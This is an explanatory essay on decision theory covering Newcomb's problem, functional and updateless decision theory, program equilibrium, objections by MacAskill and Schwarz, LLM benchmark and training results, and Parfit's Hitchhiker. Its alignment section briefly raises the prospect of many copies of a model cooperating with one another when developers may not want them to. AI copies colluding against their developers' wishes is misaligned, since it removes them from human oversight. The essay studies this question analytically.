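He then designed a case to separate people who take one box from people who follow evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's Soda, you drink one of two sodas without knowing which. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the experimenters will pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank it. The other gives you an unconscious desire for vanilla, and those who drank it get nothing for doing so. You then choose an ice cream, and eating vanilla pays $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

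Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

These evidential values are exactly those of one-boxing and two-boxing with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Vanilla's causal advantage is $1,000, as is two-boxing's. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends chocolate, as does Nozick's later weighted sum with any weights that favour taking one box. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all three chose vanilla. The sample is small, but the case shows that someone can consistently favour one box without treating every correlation as a reason to act.

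An agent using timeless decision theory treats its decision as the output of a computation that other things in the world, such as a predictor's model of the agent, may also be running. The soda does not run this computation, so the agent eats the vanilla ice cream.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, published first. He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he assembled a theory from the forum's discussions in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code S and a string X containing all your memories and observations, and you must return an output Y. The universe is like a larger program that calls S in various places. If you return Y on input X, every part of that program that runs S on X gets Y, and so does every part that runs different code with the same outputs.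 You should therefore return the output that makes the whole program run as you would like.

Dai's proposal had no separate step in which the agent updates its probabilities on what it has seen, and it became known as updateless decision theory. In many situations this makes no difference. Dai showed, for example, that an updateless agent guessing the colours of balls drawn from an urn would give the same answers as one that updated normally. It makes a large difference in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong earlier that year. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after heads. The coin has landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

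Dai wrote the case as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, the average final balances are:

Pay after heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse after heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

An updateless agent pays, whereas causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the money, since you already know that the coin landed heads and paying gets you nothing. Before the toss, most people would want to be the sort of person who pays. In Newcomb's problem you don't know whether the million is there, but here you know that you have lost, so the only question is whether you should still act as you would have wanted to before the toss.

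Dai listed two open problems. The algorithm needs a "mathematical intuition" that estimates how its output will affect other computations, and he did not know how to build one. Someone also has to translate human preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

### How functional decision theory reaches one box

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory as a single rule that covers these ideas. It starts from the fact that a function gives the same output wherever it is computed. Two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. An agent's decision procedure is also a function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. A predictor who models that procedure accurately is like the second calculator. Her prediction and the agent's act both depend on what the function returns, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive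 dependence.

To decide, the agent first supposes that the function returns "one box". She will then take one box, and there is a 99% chance that the predictor's model also returned "one box" and the closed box is full. This output therefore has an expected value of $990,000. Next she supposes that the function returns "two boxes". The closed box then has only a 1% chance of being full, so this output has an expected value of $11,000. She returns "one box" because its expected value is higher.

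Evidential decision theory gives the same two numbers, but the theories disagree about Fisher's smoking gene. The gene does not compute anything about what the agent will decide, so the chance that she has it stays the same whichever output she supposes, and smoking comes out ahead. Functional decision theory thus recommends one box without recommending that the scholar's son play baseball. The three rules differ only in what they vary. If V is the value of the outcome and "do" means setting something by hand and changing only what depends on it, they maximise:

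Evidential: E(V | act = a)

Causal: E(V | do(act = a))

Functional: E(V | do(output of my decision function = a))

Functional decision theory is most surprising when the agent already knows what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. If you then see two full boxes, the theory still recommends taking only the second. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this equivalent to paying the driver in the hitchhiker case, which the next section describes.

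The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless it pays her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once her letter arrives, causal and evidential agents pay. A functional agent refuses, because agents who refuse rarely get such letters. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a fraction f of refusers, refusing costs f × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the functional agent refuses as long as f is below one in a thousand. It refuses even after the letter arrives, when it knows the blackmailer has predicted wrongly.

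| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking gene | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Two transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Blackmail letter has arrived | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The evidential column assumes that the agent cannot use Eells's reply about knowing her own desires.

Yudkowsky and Soares also attack causal decision theory directly, with a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death has perfectly predicted whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city he chooses. The man can buy a truly random coin for $1. If he lets it decide where he goes, Death cannot predict his choice and he has a 50% chance of surviving. A causal agent turns the coin down. He treats Death's location as unaffected by his choice,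 so he calculates that one of the cities already gives him at least a 50% chance, even though he knows that Death will be in whichever one he picks. This is a serious problem for standard causal decision theory, but like the cases from Egan and from Spencer and Wells, it does not show that the functional rule is the right replacement.

That rule also has a gap. A function's output is a matter of mathematics, so at most one of the agent's two suppositions can be true, and the other is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. There is no accepted method for working out what else would be different if such a supposition were true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is the theory's main drawback, and their formula takes a map of the dependencies as an input rather than deriving it. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. But those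 mathematicians don't know the answer, while an agent that understands functional decision theory may be nearly certain which output is impossible.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theory has a version of these ideas without that gap. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could expect to do better by submitting a different one.

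In Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, each player can take or leave $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves his $1,000. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, leaves the $1,000 if the other program's code is identical to its own and takes it otherwise. If you and your opponent both submit CliqueBot, you each get $1,000,000. If you submit anything else, his program takes its $1,000 and you get $1,000 at most. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

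CliqueBot does not cooperate with a program that differs from it by even a single space. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, describes a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate. A bounded version of the theorem covers real programs, which can only search for proofs up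 to some length, if that limit is high enough.

None of this requires functional decision theory. The player who submits CliqueBot knows that his opponent's program will read it and react, so his choice of program causes the cooperation, and a causal decision theorist would submit it too. Program equilibrium therefore supports the claim that designers should build agents that cooperate with their copies, but it does not settle the older question about acts. The approach works best with short programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes large practical obstacles to the original idea and proposes having language models read the opposing program and judge approximately what it will do. Language models may be good enough for this, since the best ones in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code.

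### The Bomb and other objections

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why academic philosophers had not taken up the theory. He had refereed a paper on it for a journal, which rejected the paper. In one of his examples, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He grants that people who refuse are blackmailed less often, but you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that people's judgements about the case conflict and that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

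Wolfgang Schwarz's other case is meant to show that people who follow functional decision theory can also do worse over a whole life. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore recommends having the child, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of causal decision theory. In the discussion of *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong commenter replied that a simple expected-value calculation favours having the child. That is correct if you count never having been born as a loss, but it doesn't help anyone who already exists and is deciding what to do.

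*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives the best-known counterexample. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note says that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example.

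Functional decision theory recommends Left. If your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory should recommend the better option when you know exactly what each option will give you. This principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, rules out Left because burning to death is worse than losing $100.

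Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of this kind, replied that MacAskill was judging the choice after the unlikely outcome had already happened. Before the prediction, an agent who always takes Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, and an agent who always takes Right is certain to lose $100. Left is the better policy unless you would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid the fire. Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then calls the bet irrational. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it and judge them by how they do across that whole process.

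MacAskill had anticipated part of this reply with an example about sandwiches. If you expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus, it would be silly to choose by your old expectation. Demski answers this well by pointing out that an updateless agent chooses a policy that says what to do given each thing it might learn, and the best policy is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Choosing a policy in advance and choosing after you learn more lead to different actions only if what you would do in one situation affects what happens in another, as in the Bomb case.

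Demski's defence is coherent, and it explains why someone designing an agent in advance might want it to take Left. The gambling comparison is weaker, because a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. Another commenter, broadly sympathetic to updateless theories, thought a person with ordinary selfish concerns would have reason to take Right, and that designers could avoid the problem by not giving an AI such concerns.

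MacAskill also pointed out that a predictor need not model your reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, she might only check your nationality. Functional decision theory will probably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two boxes, even though the usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up rich, applies just as well. The theory's recommendation is unclear even for Nozick's own being, because Nozick had no reason to supply the details that determine whether applying a theory of psychology counts as computing your decision function. The argument for one-boxing thus relies, more than its defenders usually mention, on replacing Nozick's being with a predictor that models your reasoning. Demski was sympathetic to the worry, but doubted that one should want to take one box when the predictor is as crude as one that checks nationality.

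A further objection is that the physical facts about two systems don't settle whether they run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same function only if the sign means the opposite there, and nothing in the machinery determines what it means. Demski replied that we need facts about which computation a system is running anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. The objection matters least in the cases that interest AI designers most, where the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program.

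Functional decision theory is still disputed. A 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that the theory is too vague to recommend anything and that its apparent recommendations are implausible.

### Does building a one-boxer make one-boxing rational?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that you should design an agent to take one box if reliable predictors will inspect it. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that taking one box is rational. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to act as though you had bound yourself.

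Schwarz explains in his blog posts on decision theory that this leaves out the difference between committing before the prediction and choosing after it. If you bind yourself beforehand, your later self merely carries out the plan, and the commitment helps cause the predictor to fill the box. Without that commitment, your later self has a real decision to make, but it cannot affect what is in the box. Schwarz found that many of his undergraduates who favoured one box were thinking about the commitment. After some discussion, they agreed that their reasoning also supported taking only one box when both are transparent, which evidential decision theory does not recommend.

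MacAskill makes a similar distinction between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules such as not bringing the queen out early. He proposes using causal decision theory to evaluate agents, rules and acts separately. Under that approach, it can be best to be the kind of person who cooperates with a twin, even though each act of cooperation is a mistake.

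Even if we should build an agent that one-boxes, it doesn't follow that one-boxing is the rational act. That conclusion needs the further premise that an act is rational if the best decision procedure would produce it. Demski defends something like this premise. He thinks the best procedures should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. He also counts it against causal and evidential decision theory that agents following either one would choose to install a different theory for later problems. Someone dissatisfied with MacAskill's separate verdicts on agents and acts may agree with Demski. But the two sides disagree about this premise, and showing that one-boxing machines win more money can't establish it.

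An engineer doesn't need the premise, but still has to show that functional decision theory is the best theory to build into an agent. Schwarz suggests building an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about others. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two twins get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A twin who cares equally about both sentences counts a total of 2 years if both stay silent and 10 in every other case, so she never does worse by staying silent. This agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

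The best decision theory for an agent also depends on its environment. For example, designers should not install functional decision theory in an agent if its world punishes agents for using that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they mean to compare theories only on fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on why. They acknowledge that fair problems are difficult to define. A game could punish any agent that acts the same way as a copy of a functional decision theory agent. The outcome would depend only on behaviour, but a functional decision theory agent would always lose.

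### What language models choose

Any attitudes a language model has toward decision theory come from its training, not from a theory its developers programmed in. Researchers have begun to measure these attitudes, mainly with a set of questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, and Oesterheld wrote the great majority of them. Of these, 407 have a correct answer that does not depend on which decision theory is right, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for instance on whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

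*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces one of the questions with a correct answer, about whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Answering such questions correctly requires knowing, for example, that an evidential decision theorist who saw that both boxes were full would take both, and might therefore pay not to look. The paper also uses the questions to measure how similar two models are, and finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

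According to *Every Major LLM Is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with stronger general abilities and better scores on the factual questions were more likely to favour one box. Newer models fit that trend. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported an informal check in which models including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o chose one box. The *Smoking Thirder* post found that models from early 2026 chose one box and also chose to smoke in the gene case, as functional decision theory recommends. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, found a related gap, with scores of 93.8% on questions about evidential decision theory and 48.7% on those about causal decision theory.

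The trend may reflect the models' training data, which includes the debate over the problem, rather than smarter agents seeing the merits of one-boxing. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and the site has produced a great deal of text on the subject. Most human specialists, who also understand the problem well, favour two-boxing. A model may also act differently from how it says it would when something depends on the choice.

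*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* offers better evidence, because its experiment changed a model's training and measured the effect. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, a series of prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both players cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player lost 1. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the model's other answers to the same prompt, and reinforced those that scored above average.

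Suppose that a fraction q of a large group of answers cooperates. Then the scores are roughly:

Cooperate: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

Defect: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q

Defecting always scores 1 point more, so training makes it more common. But the group's average score is q, which falls towards zero as defection spreads. The scoring method compares acts while holding everyone else's acts fixed, as the dominance argument does. It therefore favours causal reasoning, even though a model that always cooperated with its copies would score higher.

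The training also affected Kimi's answers about decision theory in the abstract. It became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not trained on these games, each favoured functional decision theory in all 100 answers. The researchers caution that their set-up was artificial and that developers could perhaps override the effect easily. Still, the result undermines the idea that rewarding winning in training will produce agents that take one box, because the outcome depends on how the training process scores their choices.

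### Decision theory in alignment research today

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected to specify an AI's decision rule formally, so the rule was one of the first things to get right. Current systems learn their behaviour, and decision theory has become a specialist subject within alignment research, though mathematicians can still work on the old questions. *Math for AI safety* includes cooperation between programs as a topic, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses Newcomb's problem in a study of learning agents designed to do well in the worst case.

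The Kimi researchers think the decision-theoretic attitudes of more powerful models could be extremely important for how well the future goes. Developers run many copies of the same model, and those copies will have to interact. Whether they cooperate may depend on which arguments about Newcomb's problem their training happened to reinforce, and developers do not always want them to cooperate. This is a reason for concern even if the debate between one-boxers and two-boxers is never settled.

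## Parfit's desert case and the hitchhiker named after it

The case that writers on alignment call Parfit's Hitchhiker is about whether to pay a driver who has already rescued you from the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the two transparent boxes to it. The case is based on one paragraph in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a motorist's car has broken down and the worst he faces is a night in the desert.

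### The original case

Parfit's narrator is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He manages to stop the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He can't pay until they arrive, so the stranger has to rely on his promise.

Parfit adds two stipulations. The narrator is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him than keeping the money, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert for the night. Parfit concludes that the narrator would have been better off if he were trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse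 for him.

One could object that the narrator could get home by deciding to keep his promise. Parfit answers that you cannot decide to do something you know you will not do. The narrator knows what he is like and that paying will be worse for him when the time comes. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests. Parfit also assumes that the narrator would believe this only if it were true, in which case he already has the better disposition.

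The philosopher Gregory Kavka had published a similar puzzle in 1983. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You would drink it the next afternoon, but you will have the money before then, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. A LessWrong commenter later said that Kavka's puzzle is about whether you can intend something and the hitchhiker's is about what somebody else predicts, though Parfit's own paragraph involves both.

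### Why the self-interest theory survives

Parfit was examining what he called the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is for his life to go as well as possible for him, and that it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for him. Parfit called a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aims it sets will, on the whole, achieve them less well.

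Parfit set aside people who are merely bad at pursuing their interests, such as a thief who keeps getting caught. The desert case is more interesting because the narrator makes no mistakes. No other choice that night would have gone better for him, and he is stranded because of the kind of person he is.

The desert case was Parfit's second example. In the first, a writer named Kate cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. If she cared less, she would find her work boring, which would be worse. So if happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate is better off with a desire that sometimes makes her act against her own interests. But someone who thinks a life goes well when the person's strongest desires are fulfilled can deny that Kate is acting against her interests. Parfit added the desert case because he needed an example that such a reader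 would accept too.

Parfit thought both cases show that the theory is self-defeating in this indirect sense, but not that it fails in its own terms. Under the theory, the narrator should have whichever disposition would make his life go best, and that need not be the disposition of someone who is never self-denying. If he can become trustworthy, he should. If he could have changed and didn't, he acted against the theory. Parfit compares him to a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and then dies, a death nobody would blame on the doctor.

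It might be impossible for the narrator to become trustworthy while he still believes that keeping a promise is irrational when doing so would be worse for him. Under the self-interest theory, he should then come to believe some other theory, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist who also makes him forget the treatment. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that everyone should stop believing it. He grants that it is natural to hope that the best theory of rationality is simpler than that, but he sees no reason to assume it is.

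### Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery

Under the theory, the narrator should become someone who will pay the stranger, even though the payment itself is irrational. To show that a good theory can have this odd implication, Parfit borrowed an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had written about how an apparent weakness can help someone in a conflict.

A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber demands the gold in the safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless the man hands it over within five minutes. If the man complies, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't report his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber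 that he loves his children and would like him to kill them. Threats and torture are useless against him in this state, so the robber's best option is to flee.

Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is crazy. Parfit uses this case to reject a principle he labels (G1). According to (G1), if it is rational to give yourself some motive and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it cannot be irrational to act on that motive. While the robber is in the house, the man's drugged state meets both conditions, yet his acts are still irrational, which Parfit calls "rational irrationality".

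The same description fits a narrator who has made himself trustworthy. According to the self-interest theory, he was rational to become someone who would pay, but he acts irrationally when he pays. This need not trouble him, since being someone who sometimes pays irrationally is what gets him lifts home.

Parfit uses the desert case to argue only that we cannot refute the self-interest theory by pointing out that people who never act against their own interests sometimes get stranded. He argues later in the book that we should reject the theory, and he allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep a promise that is against one's interests.

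### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky retold the case in 2009, in a LessWrong post about decision problems that he could not yet solve. He changed almost every detail.

| | Parfit, 1984 | Yudkowsky, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | A motorist who is never self-denying | You, a selfish and ideally rational player of games |
| Cost of being left behind | A night in the desert | Death from thirst |
| Driver | A stranger | A selfish and ideally rational player of games |
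| Why lying fails | The traveller blushes, or his voice gives him away | The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is an expert at reading faces |
| Price | A "great reward", paid at the traveller's home | $100 from a cash machine in town |
| Theory under discussion | The self-interest theory | Causal decision theory |

Because the traveller's life is now at stake, the driver has to be perfectly selfish. An ordinary stranger might well refuse to drive someone home at midnight for a promise he doesn't believe, but most people would pick up a dying man for nothing. It also matters that the traveller is now caught by the driver's skill and not by his own inability to lie. Parfit's narrator gives himself away to everyone he meets, so he has a general reason to be trustworthy, whereas Yudkowsky's traveller has the bad luck to meet one expert at reading faces.

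The most important change is that the hitchhiker case is about causal decision theory instead of the self-interest theory. Unlike the self-interest theory, causal decision theory doesn't specify what a person should care about, so a causal decision theorist who cared enough about honesty, or about the driver, would pay in town. Yudkowsky makes the two theories coincide by stipulating that the traveller is selfish. His traveller realises that there will be no reason to pay once they reach town, answers "Yes" anyway, and watches the driver leave. Yudkowsky comments, "If only you weren't so rational!" and attributes this outcome to the causal decision theory of mainstream philosophy.

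Later accounts present the case as a test that theories pass or fail. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* introduces it as a problem "for testing decision theories". Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* raises the price to $1,000 and reports that causal decision theory "Dies in the desert". Evidential decision theory does too, because once the traveller can see that she is in town, paying gives her no further evidence that she has been rescued. Arbital also considers the case easier to motivate than Newcomb's problem, since the driver has an understandable motive and there is no need to explain why an alien is handing out boxes of money.

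Parfit and Yudkowsky both think that the traveller would be better off as someone who pays, and that a self-interested agent who could change itself in advance would make itself one. They disagree about whether this counts against a theory that calls paying irrational. Yudkowsky thinks that a theory an AI would edit out of its own code is of no use to the AI's designer, and that a good theory would recommend paying in the first place. Parfit thinks a theory can advise people to adopt a disposition it classes as irrational, or even to believe a different theory, without this being evidence against it.

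Yudkowsky's version is sound as a design problem, since an engineer who expects an AI to face such drivers should build it to pay. It refutes causal decision theory only if a correct theory never advises anyone to abandon it. Parfit considered and rejected that premise in the same chapter, but a reader who knows only the name of the case could easily assume he accepted it.

### How the source got lost

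The name did not help anyone find the original, because Parfit's paragraph does not contain the word "hitchhiker". In 2013 a LessWrong commenter complained that a Google search turned up no reference to Parfit's Hitchhiker independent of LessWrong, and asked whether the dilemma came from Parfit or Yudkowsky had made it up. Other users looked for a source, and one answered that it was in *Reasons and Persons*. The Alignment Forum's entry, last updated in 2022, still gives Yudkowsky's post as the source of the story and reproduces his text, but does not mention Parfit's book.

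Philosophers were also using the name by then. Greene (2013) quotes Parfit's paragraph under the heading "Parfit's Hitchhiker" in *Rationality and Success*, a Rutgers doctoral dissertation. In Greene's quotation, perhaps from a later printing, the narrator asks the stranger to "rescue" him, while in the 1984 text he asks for a lift home. Greene then refers to a possible death in the desert.

On LessWrong, the case moved further from its source. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* replaces the driver with Omega, a perfect predictor, and cuts the price to one cent. It also removes the promise, so Omega rescues you only if it foresees that you will pay when you recover. The post uses this version to explain morality, with natural selection in the role of Omega, because parents who would not make the sacrifices of raising children leave no descendants. On this account, our moral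 feelings are traces of a decision theory that recommends some acts even when they bring the agent no future benefit.

One commenter replied that ordinary decision theory can explain the same behaviour, because people dislike breaking promises and are bad at hiding their intentions. The hitchhiker promises sincerely, the driver sees that he is probably sincere, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking his word would feel worse than losing the money. This is probably true of most human hitchhikers, and Arbital concedes that an honest reader would just keep the promise. But it changes the stipulations by removing the conflict, since someone who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 is better off paying even in town.

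### How well the driver has to read faces

Greene argues that the driver's ability to predict the traveller's action is what matters in the case, and that reading the traveller's beliefs is only a means to this. A traveller might sincerely believe that he will pay and then change his mind. Parfit's original case rules this out by assuming that the narrator would believe he will pay only if it were true. Greene's description has the advantage of being quantifiable.

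Suppose that the traveller values rescue at $1,000,000 and that the driver charges $1,000. Let p be the chance of rescue for someone disposed to pay, and q the chance for someone disposed to refuse. Before the driver decides, the two dispositions are worth:

Disposed to pay: p × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = p × $999,000

Disposed to refuse: q × $1,000,000

Greene uses chances of 90% and 10%, which make the disposition to pay worth $899,100 and the disposition to refuse worth $100,000. But the driver can be far worse at reading faces than this. The disposition to pay is worth having whenever

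p − q > p ÷ 1,000

Since p can't be more than 1, the disposition to pay is always worth having if it raises the chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For example, if refusers get a lift half the time, payers do better as long as they get one more than about 50.05% of the time.

If the driver is equally good at recognising payers and refusers, she has to be right more than 50.025% of the time. That threshold is slightly below the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the traveller pays only if he gets the lift, whereas someone who takes one box gives up the $1,000 whatever the closed box holds.

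Parfit's stakes give a very different result. He did not give a dollar value for the reward or the night in the desert, but suppose the reward is $1,000 and avoiding the night is worth $2,000 to the narrator.

Disposed to pay: p × ($2,000 − $1,000) = p × $1,000

Disposed to refuse: q × $2,000

The stranger now has to be more than twice as likely to take a payer as a refuser. If she is equally good at recognising both, she has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Parfit therefore had a reason to make his narrator completely transparent. In Yudkowsky's version, the traveller's life is worth far more than the fare, so almost any skill at reading faces is enough. Arbital likewise says that a driver who is "fairly good" at reading faces could be enough.

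These sums leave out a third option, seeming trustworthy without being so. Someone who could do this would be rescued as often as someone who pays, and would keep the $1,000. Parfit thought this would often be the best disposition to have, and he excluded it by stipulating that nobody can deceive anyone. The sums also don't show whether paying is rational once the traveller reaches town. By then he has already had the lift, and he keeps $1,000 more if he refuses to pay. Parfit and Yudkowsky could accept the whole calculation and still disagree about that choice.

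### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier had already defended the view that paying is rational. He had argued since 1975 that self-interest, properly understood, makes it rational to keep our agreements, and he gave the fullest version of the argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Greene quotes one of his later examples, about two farmers, which Gauthier took from David Hume. My crops will be ripe next week and yours a week after that, and each of us would do better if we harvested both fields together. But once you have helped me, helping you takes work and gains me nothing. If you can foresee that I won't help you, you won't help me either, and we will both harvest alone.

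Gauthier called a person who always chooses the act that benefits them most a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would bring a greater benefit. If people can see each other's dispositions well enough, only constrained maximisers will find partners. As MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because of its benefits, and once you have it, it is rational to act on it.

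Parfit accepts the first step, at least for people who can't deceive others, and denies the second. Gauthier needs the second step because he wants to show that moral *acts* are rational. He identifies practical rationality with maximising "at the level of dispositions to choose", so he takes an act to be rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. On this view, the traveller who pays in town acts rationally.

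In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit replied to an early version of this argument about a dozen pages after the desert case. Shelly Kagan had suggested his first objection to him. Gauthier argued that if we accept the self-interest theory, we should believe that keeping costly promises is rational. If the theory is true, this belief is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. The argument therefore doesn't support the belief in either case.

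The dilemma is effective against anyone who argues from the self-interest theory that paying is rational, but less so against Yudkowsky, who does not derive his view from causal decision theory.

### The coconut

Parfit's other objection was a story about threats. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, which allows him to keep the other as a slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening such a person gains nothing. Then the man with the bomb momentarily forgets that his companion has changed, and he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die.

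Becoming a threat-ignorer was rational because slavery was so wretched and the risk so small. Parfit thinks refusing to hand over the coconut was not rational, because the former slave knew it would be disastrous for him and better for nobody. So a kind of act may be irrational even if it is rational to make yourself believe otherwise.

Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational but later revised his view. Parfit (2001) examined the possible revisions in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. On Gauthier's new view, it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to think that acquiring it made your life go better. The former slave no longer has reason to think so when he hears the threat, so he can rationally give up the coconut.

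Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life, which meant that acquiring the disposition did make his life go better overall. In this version, a rescue party has just landed, and the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational for him to refuse and be blown up. Parfit saw no reason why a past benefit should require anyone to do this.

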